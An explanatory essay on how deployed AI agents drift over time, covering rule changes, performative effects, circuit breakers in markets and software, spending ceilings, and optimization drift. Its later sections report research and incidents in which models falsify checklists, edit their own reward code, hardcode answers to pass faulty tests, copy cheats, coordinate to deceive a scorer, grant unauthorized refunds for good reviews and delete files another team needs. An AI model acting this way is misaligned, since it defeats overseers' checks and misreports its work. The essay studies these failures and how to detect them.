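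Here the input distribution P(x) changed, while the correct verdict on a good can stayed the same. The company had also changed the labels itself. The case fits Huk's definition only loosely, because that definition requires the agent's logic to remain sound, and this system's logic failed on the new labels. The mistake was visible to anyone who picked up a rejected can, so the case looks more like a single error repeated many thousands of times.

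It should also have been much easier to detect than the advertising losses. If the retelling is right about the cause, the share of cans the system marked as defective must have jumped as soon as the new labels reached the production line. A control chart of that share could have shown the jump without any data on later sales.

### Rules and tools that change during the work

An agent's environment includes its employer's rules and the software it works with. *Mitigating Autonomous Agent Policy Inertia Through Centralized Rule-Drift Verification* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, October 2026) warned that agents repeat outdated decisions in over a third of test cases when business rules change during a task. The figure comes from an experiment in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which measured something different from what the briefing describes.

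One study tested eight language models on a series of simulated decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Each model chose among four actions of increasing strength, and a hidden rule determined which action gave the best result. The model could try out invented cases to learn the rule. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. A new factor replaced one that had mattered, and another factor began to have the opposite effect. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the six models that had clearly done better than chance lost 26.9 points on average as soon as the rule changed. They recovered only partly, finishing 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

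The "third" comes from a questionnaire outside the task. Wang and colleagues asked the models, before the change and again at the end, which factors mattered and in which direction. The models gave identical answers both times in 36.3% of eligible episodes. A model that still gives its old description of a rule will probably make outdated decisions, but the figure does not measure how often that happened.

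When Wang and colleagues required the models to test cases at every stage, the average number of distinct tests rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by 2 points. The models were also better at detecting a new factor than one whose effect had reversed. An agent might similarly detect that a customer's region now matters but miss that long-standing customers have gone from the most profitable to the least.

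The experiment made adaptation harder than it would be in many businesses, because by default the models could not see the cases they had already decided. When they could, average accuracy rose by more than 9 points. One model did worse with this history, possibly because it relied on examples from before the change. None of the eight models was from Anthropic.

A business normally announces a new rule in writing, but the old one often stays on file. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulated an airline with over 10,000 internal documents. Coding agents built a customer service agent from these documents and then updated it through five rounds of policy changes. When service agents searched the original documents, their ticket resolution rate was 11 to 13 percentage points lower for changed rules than for new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points for service agents that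 worked from condensed notes, in which the coding agent had overwritten the old rules.

A few outdated versions did little harm. On one ticket about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four passed all 14 attempts. But on airline tickets where the agent had every rule it needed, the success rate fell from about 70% to about a third once it held six or more outdated versions. Old documents were especially misleading where the current ones had a gap. In a related test with a simulated technology company, Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause stating which team handled one type of request. The correct response was to leave the field alone or ask a human. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket and sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note. Each combination of builder and design ran only once, so small differences between them may be due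 to chance.

A gate can enforce some new rules immediately. If the maximum refund falls from $100 to $50, someone changes one number in the gate, and it blocks refunds above $50 even if the agent still uses the old limit. Rules about who qualifies for a refund, or which team should handle a complaint, often exist only in documents, so the gate will not stop an agent that follows the old version.

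Saved procedures also become outdated. Many agents store a series of steps that worked, known as a skill, and reuse it. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) found that after the environment changed, skills that had once helped could lower performance by over 10 percentage points compared with having no skill. In other cases, the cost of carrying out a task rose by nearly 40%. Sometimes the success rate stayed the same while the savings from the skill shrank, so a monitor that tracked only success would have missed the decline. Soatto's remedy reruns checks from earlier successful tasks and repairs only the parts of a skill that conflict with what the agent now observes. This improved accuracy by up to 67 points over the outdated skills. *SkillShift-Bench* (Yu-Feng Li, 2026) tested agents on three web systems and found that their performance fell most when a change affected whether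 they could still carry out the saved steps.

New tools can cause failures even when the old ones remain intact. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents with unchanged model weights a growing set of tools, skills and helper agents. Some agents then failed at tasks they had previously solved. The worst loss, 34.7%, occurred with added helper agents.

Access to current information is only a partial solution, because an agent may not check it. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) asked agents with web search for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out the obvious choice, as when a museum on a travel itinerary had temporarily closed. The agents scored up to 27.5 points lower than when the question mentioned the event directly. In more than half of the failures, the agent had not searched to check whether the relevant fact had changed. An advertising agent with access to the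 latest customer values might likewise never look them up. Its designers could have the gate compare each price with the current estimate, so that the check does not depend on the agent's initiative.

### When the agent changes its own environment

Sometimes an agent's own decisions cause the change that makes it perform worse. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt developed a general theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their examples is a bank that charges borrowers more interest if it predicts that they will default, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a distribution D that does not depend on the model, while in performative prediction they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings, so changing the model can change the data.

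An obvious response is to keep retraining. Each new model θ_(t+1) minimizes average loss on data from D(θ_t), the world that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. The final model is the best possible for the data it produces, but a different model might still do better overall because it would produce more favourable data.

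In an invented auction, the advertising agent bids $0.50 more each week than last week's price. Rivals respond to its bid, so the price of winning a customer is $2 plus half the agent's bid. A bid of $4.20 leads to a price of $4.10, the next bid of $4.60 leads to a price of $4.30, and the one after that, $4.80, leads to a price of $4.40. The process settles at a bid of $5 and a price of $4.50. Each customer is worth $4, so the business then loses $0.50 on every one. If rivals matched every increase in full, the bids would rise by $0.40 a week and reach the $5 cap in two weeks.

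A price rise caused partly by the agent's own bidding looks the same on a chart as one caused by a new competitor. A detector such as ADWIN, applied to the price, discards the old data after an alarm and treats the new price as normal. To find out whether the agent is part of the cause, the business could have it bid less for a few weeks in some randomly chosen regions. If prices fall there and stay high elsewhere, the agent has been driving them up. The test has to compare whole regions because lowering individual bids at random would not reveal the effect if rivals respond to the agent's average bid. During the test, the business will win fewer customers in the regions where the agent bids less.

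## Automatic halts in markets and software, 1987 to 2026

A circuit breaker automatically stops or restricts a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without waiting for someone to act on an alarm. The name comes from the electrical device that cuts the current before a wire overheats. US stock markets adopted the idea after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by more than 20% on October 19, 1987.

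According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, regulators hoped that a pause would let investors gather information instead of selling in panic. A falling market can resemble a bank run, because each investor has a reason to sell before the others do. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call the circuit breaker the standard tool against such runs but say it is poorly understood.

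### Market-wide halts in the United States

The exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, and before 2020 falling prices had triggered them on only one day, October 27, 1997. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, but they did not trigger a halt because the fall stayed just short of the 10% threshold then in force. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020) reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. The exchanges then lowered the thresholds and based them on the broader S&P 500 index instead of the Dow.

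The current rules, set out in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), compare the index with its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading in all US shares for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two lower thresholds can each cause only one halt a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the index reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days:

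| Date | Start of halt | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

These times come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), in which the exchanges reviewed the halts at the regulator's request. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities promptly. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which lists futures on the index, had to stop trading in them by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. The options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts began. An agent that can act through several systems poses a similar problem, because its breaker has to cut off all of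 them.

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and all the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the group consisted of the exchanges that run the halts, with trading firms as advisers. Extreme volatility also tends to subside on its own, and the group had no comparable days without a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, also an industry body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts, but it might have eased without them.

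Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold, and told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. There is therefore better evidence that the halts did little damage than that they helped.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, and the regulator suspended it on the night of January 7. A rise or fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended trading for the day, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2016). On January 4, the index fell 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed, and by 1:33 p.m. the market had closed for the day, as SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* records. On January 7, the 5% halt came at about 9:42 a.m. When trading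 resumed, the index took one minute to reach the 7% limit, DW reported.

Many observers suspected a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a halt and so make the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. During a halt, investors cannot sell their shares whatever news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, some of them sell early, and prices have to fall to attract buyers. This fall brings the market closer to the threshold, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.

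Chen and colleagues then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew, and price movements became more skewed towards large falls. These patterns agree with the model, which allows a comparison of the same market with and without a breaker. The trading data don't allow that comparison, and a day on which shares have already lost 6% is likely to be turbulent either way.

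March 2020 provides only weak evidence of a magnet effect. On March 16, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening bell, which left almost no time for a rush during normal trading. March 18 is a better test, because prices fell for about two hours before the halt, a decline the MWCB Working Group described as gradual. Just before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's for most types of security. Any rush caused by fear of the halt that day was probably small.

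The effect is more plausible in China, where the thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day. Analysts quoted in *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout* said the thresholds were too low and too close together. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed prices from adjusting to new information. Still, the halts occurred on only two days, and shares were already falling. The regulator's spokesman said that the breaker had done more harm than good but was not the main cause of the slump, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*.

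Chen recommends setting the threshold relative to usual volatility. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, a 5% move is extremely unusual. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, a move of at least 5% is expected about one day in 22, even under a normal distribution. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose daily spending varies widely.

A magnet effect requires people who know about the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. If a shop announces that its agent will stop giving discounts after the first $10,000 each month, customers have a reason to hurry, but not if the shop keeps the threshold secret.

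### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software installation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function, unused since 2003, that had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the old function's on-off switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, new orders activated the old function on that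 server, and it kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own (a short position).

Knight's one relevant check on individual orders kept each order's price within 9.5% of the market price. It did not cover these 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened, and it would not have stopped wrong orders at ordinary prices anyway. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a check could have blocked the excess orders, since another part of Knight's system had already recorded the customers' orders as complete.

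Knight also had no automatic control that blocked orders when the whole firm's exposure exceeded a capital limit. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Some trading groups had their own limits, but these did not count orders still awaiting execution at exchanges.

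Knight's main risk monitor tracked positions after execution and relied on people to watch it. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly find out where they came from. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program. While the program was still trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

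The SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, requires brokers to block orders with the wrong price or size, duplicate orders, and any order that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. To enforce the capital limit, the check before execution has to keep a running total. Knight Capital paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Unlike drift, this failure had a single cause and started at a definite moment. Each excess order contradicted the customer's instruction, while a 14.9% discount may not contradict any instruction. Knight's staff also noticed the problem almost immediately but had difficulty stopping it, whereas a business may not notice drift for months.

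### The software circuit breaker

In his book *Release It!* (2007), the software engineer Michael Nygard popularized a circuit breaker for programs that depend on other programs. Suppose a refund agent calls a payment service twice a second, and the service stops responding. If each call waits 30 seconds before giving up, 60 calls will soon be waiting at any given time. They tie up the agent's resources and may overload the payment service just as it restarts. Nygard's breaker sits between the two programs and has three states. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that traffic can flow:

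| State | Treatment of a new call | Change of state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Lets it through and counts failures | Opens after a set number of failures, such as five in a row |
| Open | Rejects it immediately | Becomes half-open after a set time, such as 30 seconds |
| Half-open | Lets a trial call through | Closes if the trial succeeds, or opens again if it fails |

A software circuit breaker works well when a call visibly fails, for example by returning an error or taking too long. But when an agent issues a wrongful refund, the payment service transfers the money and reports success, so the breaker's failure count stays at zero. The same is true of an excessive discount or an advertising purchase that loses money.

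A business could replace the failure count with a measure of harm, such as the average discount, but the half-open state would still cause trouble. One discount reveals little about whether an agent has returned to normal, whereas one successful call is good evidence that a payment service is working again. In the earlier example, discounts average 8% in normal operation and 10% after the shift, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the breaker closes whenever a single trial discount is below 9%, it will wrongly close or stay open 31% of the time. Averaging 11 independent trial discounts reduces the error rate to just under 5%. If harm depends on what customers spend over the next 90 days, the trial result will not be available until then.

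The timer is also less useful for an agent. A payment service may recover while the breaker is open, because engineers restart it or its backlog clears. During a market halt, investors can read the news and reconsider their orders. But an agent that has learned bad habits from its stored history will still have that history 30 seconds later. So after a halt for drift, someone should find and correct the cause before the agent resumes full operation.

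### The $50,000 loop and the limits of a spending ceiling

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a security review by Mandiant, which is part of Google Cloud. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case behind the headline. A financial company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The incident, which involved no attacker, cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

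Nygard's breaker might have helped here. The formatting tool visibly failed, so after a few failures the breaker would have rejected further calls to it. But the agent could have kept making other paid calls that succeeded, and the retelling does not specify which calls made up the bill.

A spending ceiling works whether or not calls succeed. Before each call, software adds the expected cost to the total spent and refuses the call if the sum exceeds the ceiling. The calls in this case cost about $3.33 each, so a per-call price limit would probably have let them through. A $500 ceiling for the task would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds at a rate of 15,000 calls an hour. Churchill also recommends capping the rate of calls, and argues that an agent should stop and ask a human when it meets an error it can't resolve.

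The ceiling has to block spending, because at this speed a report after the event comes too late. Even a limit called a cap can fail to do this. Morales, in *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget*, describes an attacker who found a forgotten access key, made 60,000 requests and exceeded a $1,400 spending cap.

Slow drift can stay below a ceiling that works as intended. Suppose the discount agent handles 1,000 orders of $100 on a typical day and gives an average discount of 8%, or $8,000 in total. The shop sets a daily ceiling of $15,000 because on its busiest days it gets 1,800 orders and gives away $14,400. If the average discount rises to 10%, the cost on a typical day is $10,000, still far below the ceiling. The extra $2,000 a day comes to $730,000 a year. Even if the agent gave every customer 14.9% off, the total on a typical day would be $14,900, which is still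 under the ceiling.

A lower ceiling of $9,500 would trip the breaker on a typical day after the rise to 10%, but also on any day with more than about 1,190 orders at the usual 8%. Total spending depends on both the number of orders and the size of each discount, so a ceiling on it can't distinguish a busy day from larger discounts. Monitoring the average discount per order separates the two.

Environmental drift may not affect spending. An advertising agent that wins 200 customers a day for $5 each spends $1,000 a day whether those customers are worth $12 or $4 each. The spending ceiling still limits how much the business can lose in a day, which is a good reason to have one.

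### When stopping costs more than the fault

Halting a system also harms the people who depend on it. During a market halt, an investor who needs cash cannot sell, even for reasons unrelated to panic. The program at the centre of Knight's failure normally handled about 1% of US trading in listed shares, so disconnecting it would have disrupted customers. But the fault cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average, and a short disruption would almost certainly have cost much less.

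Halting a drifting agent, however, can do more harm than letting it run. Suppose the discount agent used to add $5,000 a day to the shop's profit, and excessive discounts have reduced this to $3,000. Stopping it for a day to investigate would cost the shop that $3,000. The shop would do better to lower the maximum discount and let the agent continue while staff look for the cause. A complete halt makes sense when the agent's decisions do more harm than good on average, as with the accounting agent's loop. Huk's 2026 scheme accordingly uses a breaker that restricts an agent in stages.

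False alarms make full halts even less attractive. If the discount agent is behaving normally, each day without it costs the shop the full $5,000. The more sensitive CUSUM described earlier would give a false alarm about once a day at this volume, so letting it shut off the agent automatically would leave the shop without the agent much of the time.

The disruption from a halt also depends on whether anyone can take over the work. If a shop's refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and a clerk needs five minutes for each, the shop needs more than ten clerks working eight-hour shifts to replace it. If the shop no longer employs them, customers wait for their refunds while the agent is stopped.

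## Optimization drift: when an agent overuses what its limits allow, 1975 to 2026

An automatic halt works only if someone has chosen the right quantity to measure. The agent's score on its own goal is the wrong quantity for catching optimization drift, because that score can improve as the harm grows.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975, half-jokingly according to Synthesis AI, in a remark about British monetary policy. Officials had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. Goodhart said that such relationships tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, retention, the share of subscribers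 who stay, is a fair guide to profit as long as most of them stay at full price, but a poor one once an agent can raise it by giving money away.

Machine learning researchers call the same problem reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its own vision. In the same year, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points along the course without ever finishing the race. The program learned this behaviour in training, which adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well.

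Huk gives "reward hacking" as another name for optimization drift, but the two differ in whether an audit of the agent's score would detect them. An audit would expose the robot that disables its vision, because its score is false while the room is still dirty. It would miss a retention agent that keeps more subscribers by giving everyone the maximum discount, because that agent's score is accurate but leaves out the cost of the discounts.

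### Optimizing without training

A deployed agent can also optimize while its weights stay fixed. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt called this in-context reward hacking. The agent's actions affect the world, and the results become part of its next input.

They distinguished two routes. In output refinement, the agent keeps revising the same kind of output. For example, a model that could see how much engagement its earlier tweets had received wrote new ones that were more engaging but also more toxic. In policy refinement, the agent changes its approach to the task after meeting an obstacle. If a payment fails for lack of funds, it might move money from another account without permission. A retention agent could raise its offers a little each week, which would be output refinement, or start offering discounts to subscribers who had never threatened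 to leave, which would be policy refinement.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested output refinement on 23 college application essays by human applicants. One copy of a language model graded each essay and a second copy rewrote it in response, five times over. Three human graders scored each version using the same criteria, without seeing the other versions of that essay. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's grades rose well above the human ones and stayed high in the last round, when the human grades fell.

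Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without its history, gave grades close to the human ones, so the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores was not simply due to language models being generous graders. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the grader saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, which might suggest that better models are safer in this respect.

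McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found the opposite with a different task. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, they gave models a research assignment in which the models could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. After each failure, they showed the model its low reward and told it to reflect and try again. The small model gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the runs that allowed repeated attempts. The larger gpt-4o falsified it in 0.2% of single attempts and far more often with reflection. The highest rate for any model was 97%. More capable models falsified the checklist more often and after fewer attempts.

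The experiment shows that a test with single attempts can miss a strategy that the same model finds once it sees its results. A business that tests its agent on 10,000 separate conversations before launch could therefore miss such a strategy. The 97% figure does not estimate how often such a model would cheat at work, because honest work could not succeed in this task. A retention agent, however, can earn some of its reward honestly, by solving a subscriber's problem or making a modest offer.

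Later training can make such a habit permanent. McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained gpt-4o-mini on its successful attempts at a series of similar tasks. In two of three repetitions, the resulting model edited the program that calculated its reward, though rarely. Models trained on examples from single attempts never did this. A business that trains its next retention agent on the conversations that kept the most subscribers would risk something similar, since those conversations are likely to include the largest discounts.

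Newer models also follow misleading feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and then showed them failed tests, some of which had wrong expected answers. Both open-weight and proprietary models sometimes changed a correct program to satisfy a faulty test, for instance by writing the wrong answer directly into the code. The models could not alter the tests, so their only honest option was to keep the correct program even though it kept failing. A refund agent that rightly refuses a refund and receives a one-star rating is in much the same position. Extra training on examples with faulty tests reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

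None of these experiments repeats the original tweet experiment, and none involves prices or refunds. Together they make it likely that a fixed model that can see its results will move towards whatever scores well, but how fast this would happen in a business is unknown.

### A retention agent and its cap

Suppose a subscription sells for $100 a month, of which $12 is profit. A 6% discount leaves $6 of profit, and a 14.9% discount results in a loss of $2.90. Any discount above 12% loses money, but the gate's cap is 15%, perhaps because the business also sells plans with higher margins.

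Of every 1,000 subscribers who threaten to leave, suppose that 200 would in fact stay at full price. Another 400 would stay for 6% off and another 200 only for 14.9% off, while the last 200 will leave whatever the agent offers. If the agent makes everyone the same offer, the results are:

| Offer | Subscribers who stay | Profit on each | Total monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $12.00 | $2,400 |
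| 6% | 600 | $6.00 | $3,600 |
| 14.9% | 800 | −$2.90 | −$2,320 |

Raising the offer from 6% to 14.9% increases retention from 60% to 80% and lowers monthly profit by $5,920. The gate passes all 1,000 offers. The 200 extra subscribers account for $580 of the lost profit. The other $5,340 comes from the 600 who would have stayed for 6% and now get another $8.90 each.

The agent ends up at the cap because nothing else in its instructions represents cost. Let s(d) be the share of subscribers who stay when the discount is *d* dollars. The agent's goal is to make s(d) as large as possible without exceeding the cap. If a larger discount never drives anyone away, the largest permitted discount is always a best choice, wherever the cap is. The business, however, wants to maximize

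s(d) × (12 − d).

Another dollar off is worth giving, for the business, only while the profit from the extra subscribers it keeps, s′(d) × (12 − d), is greater than the amount given away to subscribers who would have stayed without it, s(d). Here s′(d) is the extra share of subscribers that the dollar keeps.

The agent doesn't need to understand this mathematics to favor larger offers. If it can read a log in which offers of 14.9% worked 80% of the time and offers of 6% worked 60% of the time, choosing the larger offer is a sensible way to follow its instructions.

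Lowering the cap helps, but the agent's offers then cluster at the new limit. With a cap of 12%, it can offer everyone an 11.9% discount, which keeps 600 subscribers at a profit of ten cents each and earns $60. With a cap of 6%, it earns $3,600 but still gives everyone the maximum discount, including the 200 who would have paid full price. An agent that could identify those 200 and charge them full price would earn $4,800.

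A low cap also blocks some offers the business would want. Suppose that 100 subscribers on another $100 plan, with a $40 margin, will leave unless they get 14.9% off. Refusing them costs the business $25.10 each per month, or $2,510 in total. Separate caps for each plan would solve that problem, but no cap can identify which subscribers would have stayed anyway.

Huk suggests using the log to tighten limits. If an agent consistently offers between 12% and 15% under a cap of 20%, the cap can come down. This makes a large error less likely, but it bases the limit on the agent's behaviour rather than on what the business can afford. In this case, anything above 12% loses money. Huk recognises a version of this danger and recommends tying every change in an agent's limits to a stated business objective.

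Huk also warns that a log contains only the actions that the limits allowed. If an agent may not place orders above $1,000, its log can't show whether a $5,000 order would have paid off. A drifting retention agent leaves a similar gap at the lower end, because once every subscriber gets 14.9% off, the business has no recent record of who would have stayed for a smaller discount.

A small experiment can fill this gap. Each month, the gate could limit 50 randomly chosen subscribers of the 1,000 to a 6% discount. About 30 of them would stay, compared with 40 at 14.9%. The group would earn the business about $180 instead of losing it about $116, so in this case the experiment pays for itself. Fifty subscribers is a small sample, but a difference of 20 percentage points would usually be clear within two months.

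Huk proposes detecting the drift itself by monitoring the average discount over recent decisions, and has written a demonstration program that does so. It would also help to track the share of offers within one percentage point of the cap. If an agent is weighing cost against retention, there is no particular reason for most of its offers to fall there, so a rising share suggests that the cap is determining the discounts.

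### The refund agent that wanted good reviews

A well-known business example of optimization drift is a customer service agent that IBM described for a March 2026 CNBC article on "silent failure at scale". As the story is usually told, a customer persuaded the agent to grant a refund that company policy did not allow, then left a good public review. The agent then granted more such refunds to get more good reviews.

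The retellings differ. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, doesn't mention any persuasion. In Todd's version, the agent started approving refunds outside the policy, one customer who received a refund left a good review, and the agent continued for weeks before anyone noticed. Virtuwise mentions only unauthorized refunds and the pursuit of positive reviews. Todd credits the phrase "silent failure at scale" to IBM, while other coverage attributes it to Alfredo Hickman, the chief information security officer at Obsidian Security.

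More importantly, the two versions differ on how the agent got its goal. According to Todd, its designers built it to seek positive reviews. If so, it had the wrong goal from the start and only had to learn that refunds led to good reviews. In the usual version, the agent seems to have adopted the goal after the first good review, which would be a stranger failure and harder to prevent.

The first refund and the later ones also have different causes. The first was semantic drift, or at least the start of it, because a customer talked the agent into breaking a rule. (Customers likewise talked the agent in Anthropic's Project Vend, an experiment with a small shop, into many of its discounts.) The later refunds were optimization drift, because the agent granted them to raise a score. Better resistance to persuasion might have prevented the first refund, but a clerical mistake followed by a good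 review could have started the same process.

Very little of this is documented. Todd does not name the company or the model, or say how many refunds were granted or how much money was lost. It is also unclear how the reviews reached the agent. Without the agent's records, nobody outside the company can rule out the simpler explanation that it treated the first refund as a precedent and would have copied it whatever the review said. An engineer could test this by showing the agent the same stored refund with a bad review attached. If it still granted refunds freely, the reviews were not the reason.

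Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. Because they had the logs, their simulation is better evidence than the IBM case that this kind of failure is possible. The IBM case adds a report that something similar happened in a real business, but it isn't evidence of much more than that.

Whatever caused the failure, it would have looked like success on a chart of reviews. For example, if an undeserved $20 refund raised the chance of a good review from 10% to 30%, each additional good review would cost the business $100, but the average rating would not show that cost.

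### What tests of cheating reveal about drift

Much of the recent research on agents that pursue a score concerns cheating, which usually means passing a check in a way its designers did not intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. NIST (2025) treats cheating in evaluations mainly as a measurement problem, since the test may no longer measure what its designers think it does. It calls a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions a separate issue. Optimization drift is closer to this second issue.

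Vaid's experiments from November 2026, in which agents copied cheats from a shared record of their teammates' work, come closest to showing a change over time. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Every agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. One of the agents was a planted cheat, and none of the code was labelled. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

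An aggregate monitor would have recorded a steadily rising rate of cheating. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. The cheating depended on examples that applied to only one problem, so it was not a lasting change in the agents. A retention agent handles essentially the same problem every day, so old examples would stay relevant for much longer.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. They may have learned from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. Similarly, if a gate blocks a 20% discount but the proposal stays in the history the agent reads, the agent may still treat it as an example. Leaving rejected proposals out of that history seems a sensible precaution, though Vaid lists it as something still to test.

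Corrections worked better when they came early. After the same warning from a teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it already did. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Slow detection may therefore make an agent harder to correct, in addition to losing money, because each excessive discount that goes through adds another accepted precedent to the log.

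Agents have also cooperated to cheat when no researcher planted an example. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board to find ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the uncertainty is considerable. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence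 interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

One of its scenarios resembles optimization drift more than the other kinds of drift Faisal describes. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Much like the retention agent, it reached its goal but caused harm that its instructions did not require it to consider.

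Even so, a low score on the tracker does not show that an agent is safe from drift. The tracker gives each model one overall rate, so it can't show whether that rate would rise over months of work as the agent's history accumulates. The deleted file is also an error that someone can recognise from a single run. An agent that never cheats could still offer every subscriber 14.9% off, because that doesn't break a rule or deceive a grader. The tracker is useful for choosing a model that is unlikely to falsify its results, which a business needs if it relies on an agent's own records.

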